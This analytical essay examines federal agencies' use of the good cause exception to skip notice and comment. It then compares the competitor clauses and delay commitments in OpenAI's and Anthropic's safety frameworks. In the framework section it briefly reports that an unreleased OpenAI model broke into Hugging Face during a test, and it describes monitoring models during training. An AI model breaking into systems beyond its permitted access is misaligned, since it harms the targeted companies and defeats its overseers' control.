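But the audit counts new rules, so it could miss an emergency's lasting effects. An interim final rule can stay in force after the emergency that justified it, and more than half of the interim rules in the audit had no later final rule. The Supreme Court's decision to let the vaccination rule take effect also gives agencies an argument for the next health emergency, even if they go years without using it.

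The pandemic does not seem to have increased how often agencies issue major rules without a proposal. GAO's figures don't measure whether it made agencies or courts more willing to accept weak reasons for skipping the proposal.

### The directives on repeal

The clearest attempt to widen the exception came from the White House in 2025. On February 19, President Trump issued Executive Order 14219, directing agencies to identify regulations that might be unlawful and prioritize changing or repealing them. In an April 9 memorandum on regulations that conflict with Supreme Court rulings, he told agencies to complete such repeals without notice and comment where the good cause exception allowed it. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, he argued that the rulings gave agencies the authority to act immediately.

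The White House budget office went further in October 2025 with memorandum M-25-36. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the section that reviews regulations, encouraged agencies to look for "facially unlawful" regulations and to justify repealing them with legal arguments instead of studies of their effects. The National Law Review reported that the office would normally review deregulatory measures within 14 or 28 days, depending on their complexity. In the office's view, agencies do not need public comment or a detailed record when the argument for repeal is purely legal.

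Invoking good cause because an agency considers its own regulation unlawful is different from invoking it for a flood closure or a pandemic rule. Floods and pandemics happen only occasionally, and agencies do not control when. An agency can decide at any time that its regulations are unlawful, and it can decide this about many of them at once. If its own legal opinion is enough to establish good cause, nothing outside the agency limits how often it can use the exception.

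The White House relies in part on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, point out that the ruling is about how courts read laws, and that the Court expressly left in place its earlier decisions upholding particular regulations. An agency that repeals a regulation because of *Loper Bright* is therefore making its own choice.

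Agencies also used good cause to relax regulations before 2025. In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services postponed a requirement for restaurants to display nutrition information, partly because the compliance date was so close. The department made a broader change in March 2025, when it dropped a 1971 policy. Under that policy, it had used good cause only "sparingly" and had taken comments on rules about grants and benefits even though the law did not require it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* notes that the Agriculture Department had abandoned a similar policy in 2013.

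### How agencies have responded

Few agencies have so far followed the White House's main theory that a regulation's unlawfulness is itself good cause to repeal it without comment. Hart-Curran and Kranz, whose review runs to August 2026, found no widespread use of it. Bloomberg Government described the cases in 2025 as scattered across agencies, with the Department of Energy as the exception. That May, the department issued a final rule to remove a regulation under the President's instruction about Supreme Court rulings.

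The Department of Energy had also relied on a presidential order in April 2025, when it repealed a definition that limited the flow of water from showerheads with several nozzles. It published the repeal within a week of the order and gave no reason except that the President had directed it. The repeal had little practical effect, because almost all showerheads already met the old limit. The National Marine Fisheries Service made a similar argument in 2026 to lift a ban on commercial fishing in a protected area of the Atlantic. It claimed good cause on the ground that a presidential proclamation left it no choice.

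Agencies have used the exception more widely for environmental reviews, which the National Environmental Policy Act requires before they act. In February 2025, the White House Council on Environmental Quality used an interim final rule to remove the government-wide regulations for these reviews. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026), agencies then issued at least 12 documents on their own review procedures within three days in July 2025. Three more agencies issued interim final rules in June and July 2026. All three argued that the law did not require comment and that, if it did, they had good cause to skip it.

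Other agencies have used good cause to postpone requirements. In July 2025, the EPA gave oil and gas producers more time to meet limits on methane and other emissions. It said public comment was unnecessary because it was making only small changes to deadlines that producers could not practicably meet. For a company facing those deadlines, a postponement has much the same immediate effect as a repeal.

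### Counts for 2025 and 2026

GAO's latest audit ends on the day President Trump returned to office, and nobody appears to have published a government-wide count of good cause claims for the period since then. The best partial count is in *Access Denied* (2025), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group opposed to the administration's policy. *Access Denied* examined 591 final rules that six departments and agencies issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025. The agencies skipped the ordinary comment procedure for 182 of them, or 31 percent. They cited good cause for nearly two-thirds of the 182 and gave no reason for a quarter.

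The 31 percent covers rules of all sizes, so the nearest comparisons are GAO's higher figures of 51 percent for 1997 and 44 percent for smaller rules in 2003–2010. But the six agencies do not include the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, and GAO found that both issue many small rules without a proposal. The group also gives no earlier figure for the same agencies, so there is no way to tell from its count whether the practice grew.

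Changes in the total number of rules also make the comparison harder. If agencies complete fewer ordinary rules, the share that skip comment rises even when the number does not. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The week in regulations* (2026) counted 2,441 final regulations in 2025, down from 3,248 in 2024.

The lack of explanations is more worrying, because without published reasons a court or a critic has little to examine. In the 2026 audit, GAO could identify a reason for all but five of the 116 interim final rules, but the Union of Concerned Scientists found none for about 45 of its 182 rules. The two groups of rules differ, and GAO may have been more willing to read a reason into the text.

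Monthly figures for 2026 do not show a surge in interim final rules. The Yale Journal on Regulation counted eight in June and 15 in July. In the 1990s, agencies issued about 400 a year, or about 33 a month, according to GAO. Agencies also issued 49 temporary rules in June 2026 and 47 in July, but these imposed very few obligations.

Some of the interim final rules were important, however. In June 2026, the government used one to introduce Medicaid work requirements, a major change to the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. In July, it used another to set rules for state and local police acting against drones. Two months are too few to establish a trend, but a simple count would miss any shift toward more important subjects, because it gives a Medicaid rule the same weight as a small technical change.

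Counting rules by their labels also misses some uses of good cause. Of the 182 rules in the Union of Concerned Scientists' count, 81 were plain final rules or withdrawals of final rules, usually with no chance to comment even afterwards. GAO's 2026 method of searching for rules labeled interim final or direct final would have missed all 81, including the showerhead repeal. To find out whether agencies are using good cause for more repeals, auditors would have to read every final rule, as GAO did with its sample in 2012, and record what each one does.

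## Does comment after the fact make up for the lost wait?

Late comments make up for only part of the lost wait. Agencies often improve an interim rule when they return to it, but they have not issued a final version of more than half of recent major interim rules, and people have to comply with the interim rule in the meantime. Since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, if an agency skipped the wait without a good reason, its final rule may still survive in court if it took comments afterwards.

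### How often agencies return to an interim rule

Agencies now almost always ask for comments after issuing a rule without a proposal. In its 2026 audit, GAO found that they did so for 115 of the 116 major interim final rules they had issued this way. The exception was a 2024 EPA rule that suspended parts of an ozone plan in response to a court order. People commented on 109 of the 115 rules, and the number of comments per rule ranged from one to more than 120,000. GAO counted only comments posted on regulations.gov, so it may have missed some.

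Agencies reissued only 52 of the 116 rules as final rules, and in 49 of those they described how they had considered the comments. The other 64 rules (55 percent) had no later final rule. An agency that lawfully skips the proposal has no general duty to answer the comments it receives afterward, even if it asked for them.

The pandemic may explain much of that 55 percent. Thirty of the 116 rules concerned the Paycheck Protection Program, which was temporary, so the Small Business Administration had little reason to revise them later. But even if none of those 30 had a later final rule, 34 of the other 86 would also lack one, so the share outside the loan program is at least about 40 percent.

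In its 2012 audit, GAO found that agencies had asked for comments on 77 of 123 major rules issued without a proposal, or 63 percent. The later figure of 99 percent is not directly comparable, because it covers only interim final rules, which normally invite comments. The earlier figure also includes 35 rules whose content the agency had no choice about, so comments could not have changed it. Agencies asked for comments on 77 of the other 88, or 88 percent.

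By June 2012, agencies had issued no follow-up to 26 of those 77 rules, although people had commented on at least 15 of the 26. One of these rules, which defined a pre-existing medical condition under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, received 4,627 comments but no published reply.

The same audit comes closest to measuring how much late comments change a rule. Agencies issued a follow-up to 51 of the 77 rules and changed the text of 31, most often because of comments. For example, the Department of Homeland Security issued an interim rule on screening air cargo in September 2009. In August 2011 it removed two provisions in response to comments, which made the rule cheaper to comply with.

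This is good evidence that late comments can matter, but weaker evidence that they work as well as early ones, because GAO did not compare these rules with similar rules that went through the ordinary procedure. Agencies may also be more likely to revisit a rule when they already want to change it. The two unwanted provisions stayed in the air cargo rule for almost two years before the department removed them.

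### Why an interim rule can last indefinitely

Despite its name, an interim rule stays in force if the agency does nothing more, because the Administrative Procedure Act sets no deadline for replacing it. An ordinary proposal leaves the old law in place unless the agency goes on to issue a final rule.

In *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, the law professor Seidenfeld (2023) gives several reasons why agencies do nothing further. Their staff have other work, and a rule that partly solves a problem relieves the public pressure to do more. An agency that issued the rule to please a political constituency has already done so. Some agencies may also fear that they could not defend the rule against its critics.

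Agencies also left many interim rules unfinalized before the pandemic. In a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, Michael Asimow followed interim rules from three quarters between 1989 and 1994. Three years later, agencies still had not finalized 42 to 53 percent of them. Many of the unfinalized rules were FAA aircraft safety orders, which rarely attract comments. Seidenfeld calculates that the share was about 27 percent without those orders.

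Not revisiting an uncontroversial safety order does little harm, but the 4,627 people who commented on the health insurance rule had a stronger claim to a response.

### What the Administrative Conference recommends

In 1995, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended that agencies request comments after issuing a rule whenever they skip the ordinary procedure on the grounds that it is impracticable or contrary to the public interest, and then publish a reply to the significant points. The recommendation leaves out rules for which comment is "unnecessary", presumably because people should find little to object to in them.

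Agencies have largely adopted the first half of this advice, at least for major interim rules, but they have followed the second half less. In 2012, GAO asked the White House budget office to issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond to comments. The office refused, arguing that when and how fully an agency responds should depend on the rule and on the agency's other priorities. GAO replied that the guidance could allow such judgments, and that an agency could simply post a summary of its response online.

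GAO's suggestion seems reasonable. An agency may have good reasons to postpone a full revision during an emergency, but they rarely prevent it from eventually saying whether the comments changed its mind. A short reply would also give the public something to contest.

ACUS returned to the subject in December 2024 with *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption*, which calls public participation essential to rulemaking. ACUS started the project behind it to recommend when agencies that find good cause should consult the public, including before they issue the rule. As part of the project, ACUS also considered targeted outreach, meetings with affected people, and how agencies should use what they learn.

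An agency that has good cause to skip the formal procedure can still consult people before the rule takes effect. The Coast Guard spoke to shipping representatives before it closed the Missouri River, although it had only a day. Such conversations favor people the agency already knows, so they cannot replace an open invitation to comment, but they can reveal an obvious mistake before anyone has to comply with it.

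### The case for acting first and listening later

Seidenfeld argues that courts should let agencies use interim rules much more often, even without an emergency. When Congress created the good cause exception in 1946, it expected notice and comment to be quick. He cites an estimate that the EPA takes more than 600 days on average to get from a proposal to a final rule. Meanwhile, the public goes without whatever benefit the rule would bring.

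Courts cannot easily tell whether skipping comments is worth it in a particular case. A judge would need to see the comments to know how much they would have improved the rule, but requiring the agency to collect them would impose the delay that the exception is meant to avoid. An interim rule can avoid this problem because the public gets the benefit immediately and the agency can correct the rule later.

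Seidenfeld attaches strict conditions to this proposal. The agency must have evidence that the interim rule is probably better, by standards nearly everyone shares, than the existing situation. He would have blocked the interim rule that applied sex offender registration to people with earlier convictions, because the Attorney General offered no evidence that it would reduce crime. The seven months the Attorney General took to issue the rule do not trouble him.

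He would also exclude rules that rest mainly on contested values. Otherwise each new administration could immediately reverse its predecessor's choices, and the public would lose its say on political questions. This condition would rule out many of the quick repeals that the White House has encouraged since 2025.

His next condition concerns rules that require expensive investments, because these can make a mistake permanent. In his example, an agency knows of one pollution control, which brings benefits of $3 billion a year and costs $2 billion, and orders companies to install it. Commenters then point out a different technology with benefits of $5 billion and costs of $3 billion. It would have been the better choice at the start, with a net benefit of $2 billion a year instead of $1 billion. But once companies have installed the first technology, switching adds only $2 billion in benefits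 for another $3 billion in costs, so the agency should keep the worse one.

In this example, waiting a year for comments would have cost $1 billion and gained $1 billion in every later year, so the gains would soon have exceeded the cost. Seidenfeld then raises the yearly benefits to $50 billion and $52 billion and leaves the costs unchanged. A year's delay then loses $48 billion, which the better technology would take 48 years to recover. In that case, the agency should act immediately, even though it will probably choose the worse technology.

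Finally, every interim rule would need an expiry date. The agency would propose the date and explain why it could not finish sooner. It could extend the date only for a serious emergency it had not known about when it issued the rule. People could also challenge in court a decision to let the rule lapse, so the agency could not avoid review by doing nothing.

Asimow considered a general expiry requirement and rejected it as impractical. He worried that deadlines would pull staff away from more important work and push agencies into hasty decisions. Seidenfeld replies that an agency takes on this work when it decides to make a permanent rule, and that a court can strike down a hasty one. His reply is convincing for major rules, which are few and affect many people. For hundreds of minor rules a year, the paperwork could easily take more effort than it is worth. Some federal laws already set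 such time limits. Temporary tax regulations, for example, expire after three years. Some states also put expiry dates on their emergency rules.

Two other scholars, Kristin Hickman and Mark Thomson, fear that agencies would use interim rules for almost everything if courts accepted them easily. Seidenfeld answers that under his conditions an interim rule would take more work than an ordinary one, because the agency would still have to take comments and might have to defend both versions in court.

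A harder problem for him is that courts would have to decide whether a rule is clearly beneficial before its critics have commented. His example is a ban on noncompete agreements for workers with no trade secrets and little costly training. He says these agreements do nothing for employers except restrict competition. That may be true, but employers might know of another purpose, which an agency would learn about through comments.

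### Whether agencies listen once they have acted

Many judges have doubted that an agency will seriously reconsider a rule it has already put into force. In 1979, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals wrote that people who comment after a rule takes effect must come "hat-in-hand" to an official who is likely to resist change. Other courts have added that people who expect this resistance will not bother to comment.

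The second worry now looks weak. In GAO's latest audit, people had commented on 95 percent of the major interim rules that invited comments. Seidenfeld even suggests that later comments may be better informed, because by then people have tried to comply with the rule and know what goes wrong.

The worry that agencies will resist change has more support. Psychologists have found that people tend to look for evidence for a choice they have made and discount evidence against it. Seidenfeld accepts this, but points out that an agency also partly commits itself when it publishes an ordinary proposal. It is unclear how much an interim rule adds to the bias. If officials resist change because they dislike redoing their work, the added bias depends on how much work they put into the first version.

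GAO found that agencies changed 31 of 51 rules, which suggests that the bias is not overwhelming. But the count does not show whether the changes were important. Seidenfeld warns that an agency can adjust a few details to look receptive while keeping the part that people objected to.

Taking comment late also changes companies' practical incentives, apart from any psychological effect. Before a rule takes effect, a company can argue against having to buy new equipment. Six months later, it has bought the equipment and may prefer to keep a bad rule that its competitors must follow too.

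### What happens in court

Before 2020, appeals courts disagreed about what to do when an agency issued an interim rule without good cause, took comments, and then issued a final rule. Some struck down the final rule too. The Federal Circuit treated the earlier mistake as irrelevant once the agency had issued the final rule. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the agency had kept an open mind, judging by its replies to comments and the changes it made.

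The Supreme Court took up this question in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). In 2017, the government issued interim rules that let more employers with religious or moral objections leave contraception out of their workers' health insurance. It then took comments and issued final rules that kept the exemptions. Pennsylvania and New Jersey argued that the government had broken the law by not publishing a proposal first.

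The Court upheld the final rules. It held that the interim rules' request for comments satisfied the Administrative Procedure Act, and that issuing an interim rule instead of a document labeled as a proposal was at most a harmless error. It declined to apply the open-mind test. It did not decide whether the government had good cause in 2017, because the final rules were valid either way.

The Act tells courts to consider whether an error was harmless, meaning that it did not affect the outcome. Seidenfeld objects that the Court never asked whether adopting the rules before taking comments had influenced the final decision. But he doubts that cancelling the final rules would have helped. The government could have taken comments again and adopted the same rules with the same bias, or dropped rules that it might have been able to justify.

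His point about remedies is sensible for a single case, but he overlooks the effect on the next agency. The Fifth Circuit warned in 1979 that an agency could skip comments without good cause, ask for them later, and reissue the rule before a court could act. *Little Sisters* makes this workable. The agency avoids the wait, though it still has to answer significant comments and defend the final rule on its merits.

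The ruling does not help an agency that issues a final rule without ever asking for comments, as several agencies did in 2025. People can still challenge an interim rule while it is in force, and a company fined for breaking one can argue that the rule was invalid. Seidenfeld proposes that courts quickly hear requests to suspend interim rules, looking only at whether the agency had good cause.

A court that finds a rule unlawful usually vacates (cancels) it, as the D.C. Circuit did with the truck engine rule in *Mack Trucks*. It can instead send the rule back to the agency and leave it in force while the agency corrects the mistake (remand without vacatur). The D.C. Circuit chooses between the two by weighing how serious the mistake was against how much disruption vacating the rule would cause, a test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993).

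Leaving a rule in force can protect people who rely on it. If a court cancelled a payment program overnight, for example, hospitals or families might lose money because of an official's procedural mistake. But more people come to rely on an unlawful rule the longer it stays in force, which strengthens the argument for keeping it. An agency that skipped the wait can then benefit from the time it gained.

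### Whether skipping comment pays

Some invented numbers illustrate how these remedies affect an agency tempted to claim good cause on weak grounds. Suppose the agency gains 10 points by acting quickly and loses 30 if a court cancels the rule. The chance that someone sues is 0.2, and the chance that the agency then loses is 0.5. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × 30, or 3 points. The agency therefore skips the comments, because doing so leaves it 7 points ahead on average.

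| Situation (illustrative) | Chance of a suit | Chance of losing | Cost of losing | Expected penalty | Net gain from speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.5 | 30 | 3 | 7 |
| Court leaves the rule in force | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| A suit is likelier | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 | 12 | −2 |
| A suit is likelier, but the court leaves the rule in force | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

In the starting case, the agency would do better by waiting only if the chance of a suit rose above two-thirds. The chance may well be that high when a rule hurts a few large companies, because they can afford lawyers. It probably won't be if the rule costs a million people a few dollars each, unless an advocacy group or a state government sues for them.

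Late comments can also lower the expected penalty. Suppose a suit is likely, but the agency expects to finish a final rule before the court decides, and *Little Sisters* therefore reduces its chance of losing the rule from 0.5 to 0.2. The expected penalty falls from 12 points to 4.8, and the agency again gains by skipping the wait.

A strong remedy need not discourage agencies from acting in real emergencies. If the urgency is obvious, an agency might have only a 0.1 chance of losing a suit. Even with a 0.8 chance of being sued and the full 30-point penalty for losing, its expected penalty would be 2.4 points, well below the value of acting quickly. The threat of cancellation mostly deters agencies whose claims of urgency are doubtful, if courts can tell those claims from real emergencies and somebody sues while the rule still matters.

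## What do AI developers' safety frameworks say about rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic both make some of their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds a dangerous system with weaker ones. In 2023, Anthropic ruled out lowering a model's safety level because of other companies' models, but in 2024 it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic instead promises to delay its most capable models if its rivals are well behind or have strong safeguards. None of these clauses has a fixed end date.

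### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's blog post announcing its competitor clause only summarizes it. The full clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in a section on marginal risk, which is the risk one developer's action adds to what others have already created.

The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The blog post mentions only a release, but under the framework the clause could also apply to a rival's unreleased model. This makes some sense, because thieves could steal such a model or its developer could lose control of it. But OpenAI would struggle to learn much about an unreleased model from outside.

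OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the situation has arisen before adjusting anything. If the rival has released its model, OpenAI can run its own capability tests and try to get past the filters that block dangerous requests. But it cannot easily see how well the rival protects the model's weights or monitors employees' use of it. The framework does not specify what evidence is enough, and nobody outside OpenAI has to agree with its finding.

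OpenAI must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI could therefore meet this condition even if the lower safeguards made many smaller attacks more likely. The framework gives no figure for a meaningful increase.

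Suppose a rival releases a model that anyone can download and that helps people with basic training make a known biological weapon. Blocking the same help in OpenAI's model would then prevent fewer attacks. But if OpenAI's model gave much better help than the rival's, removing the block could still add a lot of risk. Two models at the High level may differ a great deal, so OpenAI would have to compare what they can do.

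The clause also requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay more protective than the other developer's. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this requirement with very little, and only the condition about overall risk would prevent a deep cut to its safeguards. OpenAI would also have to stay ahead if the rival later strengthened its safeguards.

If OpenAI adjusts its safety requirements in response to a rival, it must publicly acknowledge the change and share information showing that it is still more protective than the rival. It does not have to publish its assessment of the overall risk, which is the more important judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on an online forum, approves of the clause but doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective. It still considers a public promise with some evidence better than nothing.

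The clause lifts requirements only in the capability area where the rival has acted. A rival's careless release of a model for cyberattacks would not let OpenAI weaken its safeguards against biological weapons.

The clause's effect at the Critical level is less clear. OpenAI commits to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The clause covers Critical systems and lets OpenAI adjust the "level of safeguards" it requires. A halt is arguably not a level of safeguards, so a rival's release might not allow OpenAI to lift it, but OpenAI could read the clause as allowing this. The question became practical in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI classified it at that level the following month in *Path to Astra*.

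### Who decides at OpenAI, and for how long

The clause does not name a decision-maker, so presumably OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses) decides, as usual, on the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

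The company that would benefit from lower safeguards therefore decides whether it may lower them. US agencies also decide for themselves when to claim good cause, but people harmed by a regulation can ask a court to review that claim, whereas the strongest check in OpenAI's framework is the company's own board.

The framework sets no time limit on an adjustment. It does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival withdraws its model, or to check after a few months whether the lower safeguards are still justified. OpenAI does plan to review the whole framework at least once a year, and employees can report suspected violations.

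The framework also has a provision for urgent cases, which speeds up the review without removing it. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report on a fast track. The group's chair should also coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership. The Federal Aviation Administration did something similar when it shortened a comment period to divide up airport slots before the holidays.

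### How rivals affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the competitor clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. It reviews models that have crossed the same capability thresholds and any public evidence about their safeguards.

The conditions in the competitor clause do not apply to this review. The group could decide that fairly light safeguards are sufficient because rivals' models already create much of the same risk, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment or show that it was still more protective than anyone else. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may summarize or redact it to protect safety or intellectual property.

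This route is easier to use because the basic requirement is flexible. A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to the forum commentary, this phrase would fit any level of danger and doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be. A company with a requirement this flexible may rarely need an exception to it.

Rivals have less influence on whether OpenAI classifies a model as dangerous. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from tools in 2021. A model can therefore reach the High level even if a rival's model released since then already gives the same help. Without that fixed date, each dangerous release would make the next one look less dangerous.

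OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which covers the company's legal duties, has no competitor clause. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless OpenAI adds measures that reduce the risk enough. The framework also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

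OpenAI would still have to follow this second document if it used the competitor clause in the first. That could make the clause harder to use than its wording suggests, especially if a regulator took an interest. But OpenAI itself decides which risks are acceptable, and it may consider market analyses and information about other deployed models when it assesses those risks.

### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

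OpenAI may change or drop the 2025 version of its competitor clause. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced the rewrite on August 18, saying that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite only after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level in cybersecurity. During a test, one of its unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

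As one of its new safeguards, OpenAI now monitors its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and Constantin reports that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing required. A rival that did not monitor its models could do the same training more cheaply, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep some kind of competitor clause.

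### Anthropic's first version: emergencies only

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy included a possible exception for responding to a dangerous rival, but only in an extreme emergency (Anthropic, 2023). The example was a rogue state, or another clearly bad actor, developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. If AI could help to stop it, Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

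This was an urgency exception, even though a rival's conduct would trigger it. It applied only if Anthropic needed to loosen its restrictions to help prevent a catastrophe. Falling behind in the market would not have been enough, nor would a rival merely selling a more dangerous chatbot.

The provision did not limit how far or for how long Anthropic could loosen its restrictions. However, it appeared under the rules for updating the policy, which required the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on policy changes. Governments had only a consultative role, but OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's later ones do not require the companies to consult governments before acting.

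In a footnote to the same policy, Anthropic rejected the argument that rivals' models could justify lower safeguards. Anthropic sorted its models into numbered AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Each higher level required stricter safeguards. A model could later move down a level if, for instance, defenses against biological attacks improved or dangerous information became easier to find.

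Anthropic did not count other companies' language models as a source of that information, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. It reasoned that a catastrophic risk from a rival's model did not make the same risk acceptable in its own. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could pause training if necessary.

### The footnote of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic adopted almost the opposite position. It removed the emergency provision from the part of its policy about policy changes and added a footnote there. Under the new footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. The rival's actions would have to pose a serious risk to the world.

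Anthropic kept the footnote word for word in the May 2025 version. OpenAI had published its own competitor clause the month before, so for a time both companies had broadly similar exceptions, though Anthropic's had fewer conditions.

Anthropic wrote that in such a situation the additional risk from its own models "would be small". OpenAI's clause requires the company to assess this each time, whereas Anthropic assumed it in advance. The assumption is doubtful if, for example, the rival has only one dangerous model with a few users, because a second one with many more users could increase the risk considerably.

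The footnote also set no limit on how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards. Anthropic did not promise to remain more careful than the rival, and it did not specify what evidence it would need. A rival only had to be on track to pass a threshold soon, so Anthropic could have acted on a forecast.

In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The public would have learned from this that the danger was serious, and a better solution might have followed, but neither promise would have limited the risk from Anthropic's models in the meantime.

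Anthropic's procedure was stricter than OpenAI's. The footnote was attached to a rule that let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board then had to approve the changes in consultation with the trust. Anthropic would also have had to publish the changed policy before the lower safeguards took effect.

Readers could easily have missed this change of position. The October 2024 entry in the changelog of Anthropic's policy describes the changes the company considered most notable, such as changes to how often it tests its models, but doesn't mention the footnote about rivals. OpenAI did list its competitor clause in the changelog of its 2025 framework, but described the change as a clarification.

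### Appendix A: promises to delay

In earlier versions of its safety framework, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In the February 2026 rewrite, it separated the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations alone.

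OpenAI's clause holds the company to its usual requirement unless a rival's conduct justifies an exception. Anthropic's commitments that depend on rivals are in Appendix A of its framework, where the company promises to delay only if its rivals' situation meets certain conditions. The July 2026 version describes three situations.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this.
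- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

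Anthropic has not promised to delay in the situation that competitor exceptions usually address, in which rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. However, in April 2026 it added a clarification that it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even in situations the appendix does not cover.

### What happens when the evidence is unclear

OpenAI and Anthropic also treat missing evidence in opposite ways. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is dangerous before it lowers its safeguards, so the usual requirement stays in force if it cannot find out. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has strong or clear evidence about its rivals. It expects that in many cases it will not have enough information and will have to use its best judgment.

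Suppose Anthropic and two rivals will all have highly capable models within two months of each other. The first rival publishes a convincing case that its model is safe, and the second publishes nothing. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this situation, because it is not clearly in the lead and lacks strong evidence about the second rival. If the second rival then falls a year behind, it may no longer count as a company that will have such a model "soon". If so, Anthropic would have to match the first rival.

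A single secretive company can therefore prevent the second promise from applying, even if everyone else is careful. This also gives developers a reason to publish good evidence about their safeguards, because their rivals may then have to match them. Anthropic hopes the commitments will have this effect.

The promise about being in the lead is easier to end than to start. It takes effect when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a change in Anthropic's own belief is enough to end it. The appendix does not define a significant lead. The promise may also rarely apply, because Anthropic's chief executive has described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart.

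### What counts as a highly capable model

The promises to delay depend on the definition of a highly capable model, found elsewhere in the policy. A model qualifies when it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In the July 2026 version, the threshold is crossed if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

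It also happens if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much AI help, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must point to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold (3 × 3) a year. At double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

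Anthropic has changed this definition more than once. In February 2026, the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not qualify if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

The July change may be reasonable, since Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement and admits that this is hard to define. But the change also affects when the promises to delay apply, so someone checking whether Anthropic had weakened those promises would need to compare the definitions as well as the appendix.

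### When Anthropic argues that its own share of the risk is small

Anthropic's safety policy no longer has a clause that expressly lets the company lower its safeguards because of a rival. The company can still go ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, but the policy attaches extra duties to this argument.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the risks of its models and why it believes the benefits justify them. If it finds that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, and it justifies continuing partly by its small share of that risk, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

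Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the argument about rivals is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the report too. This is a stronger internal check than OpenAI's, where the board can reverse a decision but does not have to approve it first.

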